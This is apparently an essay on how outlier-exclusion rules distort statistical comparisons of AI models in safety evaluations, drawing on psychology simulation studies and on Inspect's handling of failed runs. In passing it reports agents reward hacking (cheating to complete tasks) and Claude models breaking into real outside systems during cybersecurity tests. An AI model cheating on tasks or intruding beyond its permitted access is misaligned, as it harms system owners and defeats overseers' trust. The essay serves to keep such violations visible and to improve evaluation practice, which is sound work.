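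A shared cut-off can hide even larger differences. If model A has 4 violations in 200 runs and model B has 30 in 200, the combined rate is 8.5%, and a shared 3-sigma rule deletes all 34 violations. If each model had its own cut-off, B's 30 violations would remain.

Anyone who looked at the raw list would probably see that a filter had deleted every 1. The mistake is easier to make in a script that applies the same cleaning step to every column, whether it holds scores or zeros and ones.

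### When each run is an average over many prompts

The thresholds hold for filters applied to individual yes-or-no results, but filters are often applied to averages instead. If a run consists of 500 prompts, each with an independent 10% chance of a violation, the run's score averages 10% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Such scores are close to normally distributed, so a 3-sigma rule drops very few runs, and the false-positive rate is near the 5.6% calculated for normal scores.

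Averaging helps less when violations are rare. With 50 prompts per run and a 1% violation rate, about 61% of runs contain no violation, 31% contain one, and 9% contain two or more. A 2-sigma rule drops all the runs with two or more violations and no others, so the measured violation rate falls from 1% to 0.67% and the model looks a third safer than it is. Scores on short, difficult tests are skewed in the same way.

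The effect also depends on what the evaluator averages over. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's figure is 8.0%. A hypothetical agent could reach that figure by cheating in 8% of the runs in every scenario, and a 3-sigma rule applied to the 25 scenario averages would drop none of them. Another could reach it by always cheating in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The rule would drop those two scenarios and give the second agent a score of zero, hiding a pattern of cheating that a developer would want to know about.

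### When the extreme run is the finding

Most experiments are meant to measure an average, and outliers make it harder to measure. In a safety test, researchers are often looking for something that should almost never happen, and an outlier may be an instance of it.

One reason is that a model can give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out. Angell and colleagues measured how much a single attempt can miss by putting 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), to five small open models. When each model gave one answer per query, always choosing the most likely token, four of the five answered between 0.3% and 1.6% of the queries harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per query, those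 four had given at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of the queries.

The extra samples also changed which model looked safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per query it gave them to more. A 3-sigma filter applied to each query's samples would delete all the harmful answers to any query with fewer than 1,000 of them in 10,000, which would remove most of what the repeated sampling had uncovered.

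Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query draws out the harmful behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, which lets the researchers forecast risks at up to a thousand times the number of queries they tested. An outlier rule would remove the extreme values the forecast depends on.

One harmful answer can outweigh hundreds of safe ones, but only when harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a test of 520 prompts to ask whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Finding no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence, while finding one multiplies them by 1.54. Deleting that one answer therefore turns weak evidence for the higher rate into weak evidence for the lower rate.

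When the rates being compared are higher, such as 1% and 0.5%, a clean result from 520 prompts is strong evidence for the lower rate. One harmful answer also favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate should have produced about five. So a single violation does not show that a model is worse than its rival, and an evaluator has to count it with all the other results. Deleting it would still overstate the odds in the model's favour by a factor of two. Kaur treats whether a model can produce a harmful output at all as a separate question. A failure that the evaluator can reproduce is strong evidence that it can, while clean results provide almost no evidence either way.

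The best argument for removing rare violations is that some of them are labeling errors. If an AI judge wrongly labels one safe answer in 500 as harmful, a perfectly safe model will show about one violation in 520 prompts. But an outlier rule can't separate the judge's errors from real violations, since both are recorded as 1. An evaluator can usually tell them apart by reading the transcript. NIST advises analysts to find out why an outlier appeared, and whether similar values are likely to keep appearing, before they consider removing it. The evaluator should also check some of the answers that the judge called safe, because correcting only the violations can lower a model's violation rate but never raise it.

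Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend recording every outlier with its cause, even when the cause is a simple error. They quote a reviewer of their draft as saying that "outliers are sometimes gems". They add that an unusual value may show only that such a value is possible. That can be the most important thing to learn from a safety test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes findings of this kind. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. If the first three break-ins are scored as 1 and the rest of the 141,000 transcripts as 0, each break-in lies about 217 standard deviations from the mean.

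Those runs were also faulty, because the evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. ASTM's rule about known departures from procedure would exclude these runs, and leaving them out of a benchmark average would be reasonable. They are still evidence of what the models do when a test environment is not sealed, so an evaluator who excludes such runs from the average needs to report them separately.

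## Simulations in which each group gets its own cut-off

The rates calculated so far hold for large samples from mathematically convenient distributions. For other cases, researchers run simulations. They draw two groups of scores from the same distribution, apply an exclusion rule to each group, run the t test, and count the false positives over thousands of repetitions. Much of this work comes from psychology, where researchers often remove outliers from skewed scores before comparing groups.

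### Short, difficult tests

Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, first reviewed how psychologists handle outliers. They report the counts in a companion article, *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* (2014). Six psychology journals published 353 articles containing the word "outlier" between 2001 and 2010. Bakker and Wicherts read 137 of them, and in 108 the researchers had removed outliers before the analysis. Most used a sigma rule, and hardly any used the IQR or MAD rules.

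They then simulated t tests on sum scores, such as the number of questions a person gets right, using artificial and real psychological data. On a short and difficult test, a 2-sigma rule produced false positives in more than 20% of comparisons, over four times the nominal rate and about twice the 10.9% calculated for normal scores.

On such a test most people score close to zero and a few score much higher, so the only long tail is on the high side. Errors in the estimated standard deviation therefore don't cancel between the two ends of the window as they would with normal scores. When the average is near zero, the lower limit falls below zero and removes nobody, so a window that is too narrow removes only high scores and pulls the average down. This gets worse when a group happens to contain few high scores, because its low average and low standard deviation both lower its upper limit,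 and the rule then removes some of the few high scores it has.

The exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and tails off to the right, is a smooth version of this shape. For large samples from it, the calculated false-positive rate is 12.3% with a 2-sigma rule and 9.6% with a 3-sigma rule. The 3-sigma rule therefore nearly doubles the nominal rate here, whereas it raises the rate only to 5.6% for clean normal scores.

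Sum scores are also whole numbers, so a tiny shift in the limit can remove every run with a particular score. A safety benchmark with few violations produces scores like this. Suppose each run consists of five prompts, the score is the number of violations, and an evaluator runs two models 200 times each:

| Violations in the run | Runs of model A | Runs of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 108 |
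| 1 | 71 | 70 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

In 1,000 prompts each, model A has 113 violations and model B has 117, and the difference is not significant (t test, p = 0.78). When each model gets its own cut-off, the upper 2-sigma limit is 1.96 violations per run for A and 2.03 for B. This removes all 20 of A's runs with two or three violations, but only three of B's. A then averages 0.39 violations per run, more than a quarter below B's 0.55, and the difference is significant (p = 0.01).

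This is common at that violation rate. If every prompt has an 11.5% chance of a violation, the 2-sigma limit in a very large sample is almost exactly 2, so about half of all samples lose their runs with two violations. When the filter removes these runs for only one model, it creates a gap of about 0.15 violations per run between the models, or roughly two and a half standard errors with 200 runs per model. Longer tests make this gap smaller, because each possible score accounts for a smaller share of the runs.

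### Separate limits for each condition

Psychologists call the groups they compare conditions, so in a comparison of AI models, each model is a condition. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, surveyed recent papers in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and found that researchers widely use both separate cut-offs for each condition and a single cut-off shared by all conditions. He points out that common ways of plotting data encourage separate cut-offs. For example, a box plot drawn for each condition usually marks the points that the IQR rule would drop from that condition alone.

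André drew scores from a single distribution and split them at random into two groups. According to Karch, the design crossed three group sizes (50, 100 and 250), three distributions (normal, normal with added outliers, and log-normal, which has a long right tail), three exclusion rules (sigma, IQR and MAD) and three cut-offs (1.5, 2 and 3). That makes 81 combinations, not counting the different statistical tests. When each group had its own cut-off, false-positive rates reached 43% across the simulations and a reanalysis of existing data.

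A 1.5-sigma rule discards 13% of clean normal scores, and the large-sample formula then gives a false-positive rate of 17.5%, well below 43%. The worst cases must therefore involve skewed scores, added outliers or a harsher rule, so 43% is a poor estimate of the rate for a 2-sigma rule on an ordinary benchmark.

André also objects on logical grounds to separate cut-offs for each group. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models do not differ, so a score of 52 should be equally unusual from either. An evaluator who discards a 52 from model A but keeps a 52 from model B has treated the models as different before testing whether they are. André concludes that exclusion should be blind to the hypothesis, and shared cut-offs are one way to do this.

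*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a published reply to André, defends separate cut-offs for each group. It notes that he left out the situation for which earlier methodologists had recommended them, in which shared cut-offs would worsen selection bias. The reply tested that situation and confirmed the recommendation. But this defence depends on which faulty scores an evaluator expects, and it gives no reason to apply separate cut-offs to sound scores.

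All of these rates are averages over every simulated comparison, including those in which the rule dropped nothing. Fonnesu and Kuczewski (2019), in *Doubts on the efficacy of outliers correction methods*, kept only pairs of samples in which the rule flagged at least one score, although every score was sound. They collected 10,000 such pairs for each rule and sample size. These pairs represent the situation of an evaluator who has seen an odd-looking run and must decide what to do with it.

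For normal scores, the t test's false-positive rate stayed at about 5% when the flagged scores were kept, but rose under every deletion rule tested. The increase was largest in small samples, where one deleted score is a bigger share of the data, and it disappeared for the 3-sigma rule at 500 scores or more. For log-normal scores the increase was stronger and grew with the sample size. A log-normal distribution has such a long tail that one huge score can greatly shift a group's limits, so even two large groups can have quite different limits. Pulling extreme scores in to the 2-sigma limit instead of deleting them, so that a high score still counts as high, did not raise the rate for normal scores.

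### Dropping items within a run

Research on reaction times seems to contradict all this. A well-known 1993 study by Ratcliff, cited in *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* (Vankov, 2023), found that none of the usual exclusion methods raised the false-positive rate.

The likely explanation is that the t test treats each participant's average as one observation. In a reaction-time experiment, each participant completes many trials, and the researcher drops the anomalous ones, averages the rest, and compares the participants' averages. If each participant's limits come from that participant's own trials, the filter adds a different error to each average. Those errors widen the spread between participants, and the t test accounts for them because it calculates its standard error from that spread.

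The same distinction applies to AI evaluations. The false positive rate should stay at about 5% if an evaluator drops odd prompts within each run, using limits computed from that run alone, and then compares run averages, but not if the evaluator drops whole runs. Dropping prompts may still delete the violations the benchmark is meant to count.

The protection depends on the analysis that follows the exclusions. *Multiverse simulation to explore the impact of analytical choices* combined ten exclusion methods with five statistical models on simulated reaction times. In the worst combination, a 2-MAD rule followed by a complex linear mixed model, 19.3% of the results were false positives. Mixed models usually analyse individual trials instead of averages, so they can fail to account for errors that the filter introduces into many trials at once. The mixed model itself may also have caused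 some of the false positives.

Researchers sometimes defend giving each group its own cut-off by saying that they fixed the rule in advance. *Sequential reaching in older adults*, a study of arm movements, applied a 2.5-sigma rule separately within each condition and argued that the main danger is choosing an exclusion method after inspecting the data. This defence is reasonable when researchers filter trials and then compare participants' averages. It would not protect an evaluator who filters whole runs, because a 2.5-sigma rule fixed in advance still gives a calculated false-positive rate of 7.2% for normally distributed scores with no anomalies.

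### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the result

Choosing a cut-off based on the result it gives, the danger that study addressed, does raise the risk of a false positive, on top of any effect a fixed rule has. In the example of models A and B with ten runs each, a 3-sigma rule drops no runs and leaves the p-value at 0.18, while a 2-sigma rule lowers it to 0.02. An evaluator who tries both rules and reports the significant result has had two chances at a false positive.

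If the analyses were independent, running two and reporting any significant result would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.8%. Three would raise it to 14.3% and six to 26.5%. The real increase is smaller because different exclusion rules applied to the same scores give similar answers. Hormone researchers simulated the mildest case, in which a researcher runs a t test with and without outliers and reports whichever is significant. They used 433 testosterone readings from men and a theoretical distribution fitted to those readings. Either analysis alone gave false positives close to 5% of the time, and choosing between them raised this to between 5.15% and 6.89%. Despite this small increase, 14 to 55% of the significant findings were significant in only one of the two analyses, depending on the sample size and the exclusion rule.

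Most researchers have more than two ways to handle outliers. Vankov looked at 35 articles that one journal published between 2000 and 2020 on the Stroop effect, the delay in naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The articles used 25 different methods, and none justified its choice. Researchers who published more than one of the articles usually changed method between them.

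Vankov simulated experiments with 30 participants, each doing ten trials in each of two conditions. He added random noise to 10% of the trials and drew from a list of 20 methods for handling outliers, including leaving the data alone. Choosing among three methods doubled the false-positive rate, and choosing among six tripled it. Larger samples did not prevent this. Choosing also narrowed the confidence intervals and produced apparent effects of up to a third of a standard deviation where there was no effect.

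The problem can occur even when no data are deleted. Vankov also fitted four Bayesian models that kept every trial. Three used distributions that allow for more extreme values, and the fourth used the normal distribution. Individually, the models gave false positives in 0.25% to 6.45% of simulated experiments, but a researcher who accepted a finding from any of the four would have been wrong in 12.12%.

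The false-positive rate rises much further when analysts can try many methods. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated a regression analyst who tries twelve ways of detecting outliers, each with several thresholds, and removes outliers from one variable, the other, or both. The analyst found an effect almost 30% of the time, although the data were normally distributed and contained none. Fonnesu and Kuczewski let a researcher choose among seven methods, and the rate came close to 50% for large log-normal samples.

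These last figures are hard to compare because they mix, in different proportions, error from the removal rule itself and error from choosing a rule by its result. In Vankov's experiments, nearly all of the increase comes from choosing, if Ratcliff was right that single methods do no harm there. For skewed sum scores, a fixed 2-sigma rule already gives a type I error rate of more than 20%. *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error* also covers researchers who pick whichever threshold of 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations gives significance. Stefan and Schönbrodt report that the rate then reached 45%, most prominently with skewed scores. An evaluator who fixes the threshold in advance avoids the extra error from choosing but keeps the inflation from the rule itself.

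One argument for trying several rules is that each extra analysis is another chance to detect a real effect, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out. This matters in safety testing, where missing a real deterioration may do more harm than a false alarm. Evaluators who want that sensitivity can get it more honestly by raising the significance threshold, say from 5% to 10%, because they then know the false-positive rate they have accepted.

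Choosing an exclusion rule after seeing the results can also change the balance between false alarms and false reassurance. A developer who keeps trying rules only until its new model looks safer produces extra false reassurance but no extra false alarms. A developer can also try rules until a worrying difference stops being significant. None of the simulated researchers did this, because they were all looking for an effect.

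### What published papers show

If researchers remove outliers to push the p-values of weak results below 0.05, papers that report removing outliers should contain weaker evidence. Bakker and Wicherts had reason to expect this. In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 38% of respondents admitted deciding whether to exclude data after looking at the effect on the results. Bakker and Wicherts registered their predictions in advance and collected 2,667 significant results from 153 articles, of which 92 reported removing outliers and 61 reported no exclusions.

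The typical p-value was 0.0020 in the articles with removals and 0.0029 in the others, so the evidence looked slightly stronger where researchers had removed outliers, but the difference was not significant. Sample sizes and the number of reporting errors did not differ significantly either.

Bakker and Wicherts suspect that some articles in their comparison group, which reported no exclusions, had dropped data without saying so. The degrees of freedom of a t test show how many observations it used, and in 41% of these articles that number did not match the stated sample size. Unreported exclusions probably explain some of the mismatches, though missing answers would also produce them.

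Removing outliers shrinks the standard error, which lowers the p-value of a real effect as well as a false one. Papers that remove outliers could therefore show smaller p-values even if some of their authors had chosen the rule to reach significance. The study was also smaller than planned. A calculation beforehand had called for about 90 articles in each group. Its result is weak evidence that selective exclusion is rare and does not show how often a fixed rule misleads.

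### From test-takers to model runs

The false-positive rate of a t test depends on the distribution, number and independence of the scores and on the exclusion rule, not on whether the scores came from students or language models. The results from psychology therefore apply to model comparisons wherever these conditions match. The warning about separate cut-offs for each group and skewed scores is the safest to apply, because the mechanism is arithmetic.

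The specific false-positive rates carry over less well to AI runs. Students differ in ability, which spreads their scores more widely than luck alone would. Runs of a model all use the same model and prompts, and some prompts nearly always draw a refusal while others rarely do, so the totals vary less than they would if every prompt had the same violation rate. Suppose that in the five-prompt benchmark, one prompt causes a violation 57.5% of the time and the other four never do. The average is still 0.575 violations per run, but every run now scores 0 or 1, the upper 2-sigma limit is about 1.56, and the rule drops no runs. Two benchmarks with the same violation rate can therefore have very different false-positive rates after the same filter.

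Sample size is another obstacle, because André's groups had at least 50 scores and AI evaluators often have ten runs per model. With ten runs, a 2-sigma rule drops a smaller share of clean scores, which should lower the overall false-positive rate. But once the rule has dropped a run, Fonnesu and Kuczewski's results for small samples apply, and for normal scores the increases were largest in those samples.

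An evaluator with several hundred stored runs of one model can estimate the false-positive rate directly, without relying on psychologists' numbers. The evaluator repeats the null test, which compares the model with itself, on many random pairs of groups drawn from those runs, applying the exclusion rule each time. The share of tests that find a significant difference is the false-positive rate for that model, benchmark and rule. This method works only for a rule that the evaluator can write down beforehand, so it can't measure the effect of a decision somebody made after looking at the scores.

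## Simulations with one cut-off for all groups, and with real errors in the data

Setting cut-offs separately for each model raises the false-positive rate because each model's limits depend on chance variation in its own runs. André recommends shared cut-offs, which avoid this problem. According to Karch, they never inflated the false-positive rate in André's simulations.

### Why a shared cut-off works for identical models

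Suppose two identical models have ten runs each. Chance alone decides which ten of the twenty scores belong to the first model, so all 184,756 ways to split them are equally likely. A shared cut-off drops the same scores however they are split. Every way of assigning the remaining scores to the two models is still equally likely, so large gaps between the averages are about as rare as the test assumes. This argument fails when each model has its own cut-off, because the split then affects which scores are dropped.

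The large-sample formula for normal scores leads to the same conclusion. After a sigma rule, each filtered average differs from the true average by (M + cδ)/p, where δ is the chance error in the centre of the window. δ differs between models when each has its own cut-off, but a shared cut-off gives both the same δ, so cδ/p cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other. The true variance of the gap then equals the variance that the t test assumes, and the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

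In the example of models A and B, the p-value is 0.02 whether each model has its own 2-sigma cut-off or both share one, but it is accurate only with the shared cut-off. If the evaluator chose the shared rule in advance, identical models would produce a p-value this low in about 2% of comparisons. They would do so more often if each had its own cut-off.

All of this requires the two models to have identical distributions of scores. Equal averages are not enough.

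### Equal averages but unequal consistency

Suppose two invented models are scored for harm, with higher scores being worse. Over ten runs, the steady model scores 10, 13, 16, 18, 20, 20, 22, 24, 27 and 30. The erratic model scores 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 44 and 44. Both average 20. A shared 2-sigma rule sets the upper limit at 39.4 and removes the two runs that scored 44. The erratic model's average falls to 14, and it now looks significantly safer in Welch's t test, which allows for unequal spread (p = 0.01). A separate cut-off for each model would have removed nothing, because a 2-sigma rule never drops two equal extreme scores out of ten.

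Karch simulated this situation on a large scale. The simulations used the same distributions, exclusion rules and cut-offs as André's, added groups of 1,000 and 10,000 scores, and repeated every combination 100,000 times. The two groups had equal averages, but one had four times the variance of the other, which is about the average ratio in real data. Without exclusion, the false-positive rate was between 5% and 7%. With shared cut-offs it ranged from 5% to 100%. These are the rates for log-normal scores and Welch's t test:

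| Scores per group | No exclusion | Shared 2-sigma rule | Shared 3-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 43% | 25% |
| 100 | 6% | 62% | 36% |
| 250 | 6% | 90% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 97% |

Karch examines the case with 250 scores per group and a 3-sigma rule, where the exact rate was 60.69%. In one sample, the upper limit was 8.31 and no score fell below the lower limit. Many more scores from the erratic group exceeded 8.31, so the exclusion lowered that group's average more. The p-value fell from 0.509 to 0.001.

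When all groups share one cut-off, adding runs pushes the false-positive rate of a sigma rule towards 100%, whereas the rate stays roughly unchanged when each group has its own cut-off. This is because the exclusion creates a gap of constant size between the averages, while the standard error keeps shrinking. If harmful runs form the long tail, the exclusion also always makes the more erratic model look safer, so an evaluator whose new release is less consistent than the old one gets false reassurance and hardly any false alarms.

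Loosening the cut-off can also increase false findings. For normal scores with added outliers and 250 scores per group, the false-finding rate was 51% with a 2-sigma rule and 79% with a 3-sigma rule, probably because the 3-sigma rule removed mainly the erratic group's outliers, while the 2-sigma rule removed outliers from both groups.

For normally distributed scores, the rates stayed between 5% and 8%. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the rule removes about as many scores from the top of the erratic group as from the bottom, and the group's average hardly changes. Serious inflation requires both unequal spread and skewed scores.

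Karch cites one methodologist who found it hard to think of an example of two groups with equal averages but unequal spread, and then cites two studies that found one. Language models can plausibly differ in this way. Larsen found that, depending on the model, 5% to 12% of harmful prompts got inconsistent responses across five seeds at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. Raising the temperature made refusals less stable but did not move average compliance steadily in one direction, so even a single model at two temperatures could have similar averages and different consistency.

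A prompt that always gets the same response adds nothing to the variation between runs, so a model with twice as many unstable prompts has roughly twice the variance. On that basis, these figures suggest a variance ratio of up to 2.4 between models at the same temperature, which is less than Karch's ratio of four. Totals over hundreds of prompts are also close to normally distributed, which further limits the harm from a shared cut-off. A shared cut-off is riskier on short tests, or on agent tasks where most runs go well and a few go very badly.

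### When one model really is worse

If the models do differ, a shared cut-off also distorts the size of the difference. In one of Karch's simulations, the scores were normally distributed with equal variances, each group had 250 scores, and the true difference was 0.8 standard deviations. A shared 2-sigma cut-off made the estimated difference 18% too small on average, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 56% of the time.

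The shared window is centred halfway between the two groups. In the lower group it cuts off about 4.0% of scores at the bottom and 0.5% at the top, which raises that group's average. In the higher group it does the reverse. If single runs have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, a true gap of 7.6 points shrinks to about 6.2. More runs narrow the interval around this wrong value without reducing the bias. The interval contained the true gap 86% of the time with 50 scores per group and 6% with 1,000. A 3-sigma rule did much less harm. Its estimate was 2% too small, and its interval contained the true gap 94% of the time with 250 scores per group.

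Exclusion sometimes made a real difference easier to detect. With 50 log-normal scores per group and equal variances, Welch's test detected the difference 54.5% of the time without exclusion and 94.9% of the time after exclusion with a shared 3-MAD rule, although the rule made the difference look 11% smaller. Karch does not count this as an advantage, because the test gains its power by understating the uncertainty. That criticism is right about the confidence interval, but in André's simulations a shared cut-off kept the false-positive rate at 5% when the groups had identical distributions, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether two models differ at all would benefit from the added power.

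The gain disappears when the worse model's scores also vary more. Karch gave one group of log-normal scores a higher average and four times the variance. A shared 3-sigma rule removed more than half of the true difference. With 250 scores per group, the test found the difference 44% of the time, compared with 79% without exclusion. A shared 3-MAD rule reversed the difference, so the group with the higher average appeared to have the lower one. In a safety test with harm scores, the evaluator would conclude that the more dangerous model was the safer one. Exclusion can also exaggerate a difference. When the group with the lower average had the larger variance, a shared 2-MAD rule made the estimate of a small true difference 191% too high.

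A shared cut-off can remove a model from the comparison. Suppose an evaluator runs six models ten times each. Five of them average 10 harm points, with every run between 8 and 12, and the sixth averages 60, with every run between 58 and 62. The upper limit of a shared 2-sigma rule is about 56, so the rule deletes all ten runs of the dangerous model and none of the others. The same arithmetic applies to pass/fail results, where a 2-sigma rule deletes any outcome that makes up less than 20% of the data. With eleven models, a 3-sigma rule can also delete every run of one model.

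Karch found similar problems in regression. An evaluator might want to know whether two models differ after allowing for task length. To stay blind to the hypothesis, the evaluator would predict scores from task length alone, drop the results furthest from the predictions, and only then add the models to the analysis. In Karch's simulations of this procedure with a 2-sigma rule, the estimated effect was 6 to 13% too small, and the 95% intervals contained the true value between 0% and 93% of the time.

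Karch points out that setting a separate cut-off for each group means assuming that the groups differ, while setting one cut-off for all groups means assuming that they do not. Evaluators run the test because nobody knows which assumption is true.

### When own cut-offs are the right choice

*The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, Villanova's reply to André, defends using a separate cut-off for each group where a shared cut-off would worsen selection bias by removing different kinds of scores from the two groups.

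A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Two models have ten runs each. The first normally scores about 10 harm points and the second about 30, but a grading fault adds 25 points to one run from each model, raising those runs to 35 and 55. A shared 2-sigma rule has an upper limit of about 48, so it removes the 55 but keeps the 35. The gap between the models' averages then shrinks from 20 points to 17.5. Separate cut-offs for each model remove both faulty runs and leave the gap at 20.

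Keeping all the runs also leaves the gap at 20, since the fault affects both models equally, but the two faulty runs greatly increase the standard error. So the argument for giving each model its own cut-off holds when the models' levels really differ and the faults shift a run relative to its own model's level. An evaluator who has not yet established a difference between the models can't assume the first condition.

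### Simulations with planted errors

Most of the simulations that count against exclusion contain no faulty scores, so exclusion could not help in them. Berger and Kiefer (2021) included faulty values in *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods*. They simulated 505,000 pairs of samples of reaction times, with 20 to 100 trials per sample and a true difference of 0 to 100 milliseconds. In each pair they replaced 0% to 10% of the values with faulty ones, most of them too slow, as if the participant had stopped paying attention. They then applied ten treatments, including no exclusion, and ran a t test on the individual trials, much as an evaluator would test whole runs.

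Berger and Kiefer measured how far each treatment moved the share of significant results away from the share in the original data, before they planted any faults. In one version of the simulation, every faulty value lay outside the range of the sound ones. In the other, the two could overlap. These are the average deviations in percentage points:

| Treatment | Faults outside the sound range | Faults overlapping it | Main error |
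|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 26.5 | 16.0 | missed differences |
| MAD rule, cut-off 2.5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | false positives |
| IQR rule | 10.8 | 11.3 | false positives |
| 3-sigma rule | 6.8 | 3.0 | missed differences |
| 2-sigma rule | 0.1 | 6.2 | false positives when faults overlap |

Keeping all the data gave the worst results. Errors outside the range of valid values roughly doubled the typical standard deviation, from 176 to 375 milliseconds, and making up for that would take more than four times as many trials. When the true difference was large, the share of significant results fell by about 50 percentage points. A safety evaluator who kept such errors would often fail to notice that a model had become worse, which is the best reason to exclude data.

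The IQR and MAD rules recovered those differences but also produced many false ones. On average, 5% of the values were faulty, but the IQR rule dropped 7.9% of all values and the MAD rule 10.9%. Reaction times have a long right tail even without faulty values, and these rules cut off much of it. The 2-sigma rule dropped 5.4%, close to the true share of faults, which probably explains part of its success. It would have dropped sound values even if there had been no faults.

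Berger and Kiefer recommend sigma rules chosen in advance. But their measure gives little weight to false positives, because only one of the 101 true differences it averages over is zero. They also planted the same number of faults in both samples of each pair, so the faults mostly added noise without favouring either sample. If a fault affects one model more often than the other, keeping the faulty runs can create a false difference.

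Fonnesu and Kuczewski simulated that case with pairs of 20-score samples, replacing up to seven scores in one sample with values four to eight standard deviations out. This raised the false-positive rate of the t test when they kept every score. For normally distributed scores, excluding outliers by the MAD, IQR or 2-sigma rule lowered the rate, but only when more than two of the twenty scores were faulty. The MAD rule worked best. For log-normal scores, exclusion raised the rate further, because the faulty scores widened their own sample's limits so much that the rules missed them, while the rules removed valid high scores from the clean sample.

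The rules that helped most against planted faults also raised the false-positive rate most in clean data. Loosening the MAD rule from 2.24 to 3 MADs reduced both the harm to clean data and the protection against faults. A 3-sigma rule dealt with the planted faults without harming clean samples when each group had at least 500 normally distributed scores, but few evaluators have 500 whole runs of each model.

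### What an evaluator can know about errors

Whether exclusion helps therefore depends mostly on how many scores are faulty, how extreme they are, and whether they affect one model more than another. These are hard to judge from the scores alone, because a faulty run and a rare but sound one can produce the same score. Even for reaction times, which psychologists have studied for well over a century, Berger and Kiefer knew of no evidence on the precise distribution of faulty values, so they treated every share of faulty values from 0% to 10% as equally likely.

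A rough calculation shows that the share of dropped runs that are faulty depends heavily on the fault rate and the shape of the distribution. Suppose 1% of runs are faulty, all of them extreme enough for the rule to catch, and the rest are normally distributed. In a large sample, a 2-sigma rule also drops 4.6% of the sound runs, so only about 18% of the dropped runs are faulty. If 5% of runs are faulty, that share rises to just over half. With a 3-sigma rule and a 1% fault rate, it is about 79%, but it falls to 36% if the sound scores follow an exponential distribution. An evaluator who doesn't know both the fault rate and the distribution can't tell whether a rule mostly removes faulty runs or sound ones.

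Unlike psychologists, who can't replay a participant's lapse of attention, AI evaluators can look back at a model's run if it left a transcript or a log of server errors, and they can grade a saved transcript again. Fonnesu and Kuczewski endorse a two-step procedure that uses such information, in which a numerical rule flags suspicious values and the researcher then decides what to do with each one on other grounds. For a model run, those grounds might be an empty response or a grader that crashed halfway.

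As with pass/fail results, checking only the extreme runs leaves other faults in the data, and checking only the harmful runs biases the corrections towards making models look safer. Reading a random sample of all the runs, without knowing which model produced them, avoids both problems and provides an estimate of the fault rate. The estimate is imprecise unless the sample is large. If 100 randomly chosen runs contain no faults, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

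Karch would remove or correct every clearly erroneous value, whether or not it is extreme, and use a standard test only if almost no errors can remain. When researchers can't be sure of that, Karch recommends robust tests, which limit the influence of extreme scores without deleting them beforehand. Berger and Kiefer ask researchers who exclude values to report what share they dropped from each condition and how much of that share came from each end of the distribution. In the example of the steady and erratic models, this report would show two runs dropped from the top of one model's scores and none from the other's, so readers could see where the six-point difference came from.

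## Records of what AI evaluation suites discard

In most of the exclusions that AI evaluation suites document, evaluators leave out a run because of its status, for example because a server dropped the connection, a grading model returned something unreadable, or a simulated customer gave the wrong answer. These exclusions remove anywhere from a few percent to more than a quarter of runs. Documented exclusions by score are harder to find, and the clearest case comes from a benchmark of computing speed.

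### What Inspect counts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, a software framework for running AI evaluations. A program called a scorer marks each run, and UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three possible outcomes. The scorer can mark the run correct or incorrect. It can hit an error, such as a lost network connection, and produce no score. Or it can finish without judging the answer and mark the run "unscored", for example because a grading model's reply contained no readable grade. Inspect calculates accuracy using only the runs marked correct or incorrect. If four runs end in a correct answer, an incorrect answer, a scoring error and an unreadable grade, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2.

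Evaluation suites treat a failed run differently depending on which model's output failed. If the model under test answers in the wrong format, returns nothing or refuses, the run normally stays in the denominator with a score of zero. If the grading model's reply is unreadable, the run is dropped. This distinction is sensible, but the dropped runs may not be typical. A grading model might decline to grade the most dangerous answers, which would make the tested model look safer than it is.

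By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, so nobody can lose runs without noticing. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains three settings that change this:

- `fail_on_error` sets how many errors to tolerate. At 0.1, the evaluation continues unless more than 10% of runs fail, and the failed runs get no score.
- `retry_on_error` repeats a failed run up to a chosen number of times.
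- `score_on_error` scores whatever the model had done when the error occurred, so the run stays in the denominator.

A 10% tolerance for failed runs can hide most or all violations when violations are rare. In the worst case, every violation crashes its run, so a model that commits violations in 5% of its runs finishes the evaluation with a violation rate of zero. The tolerance also applies to each evaluation separately, so one model can lose 9% of its runs while the model it is compared with loses none. Inspect prints a warning that some runs failed, but it doesn't adjust the comparison.

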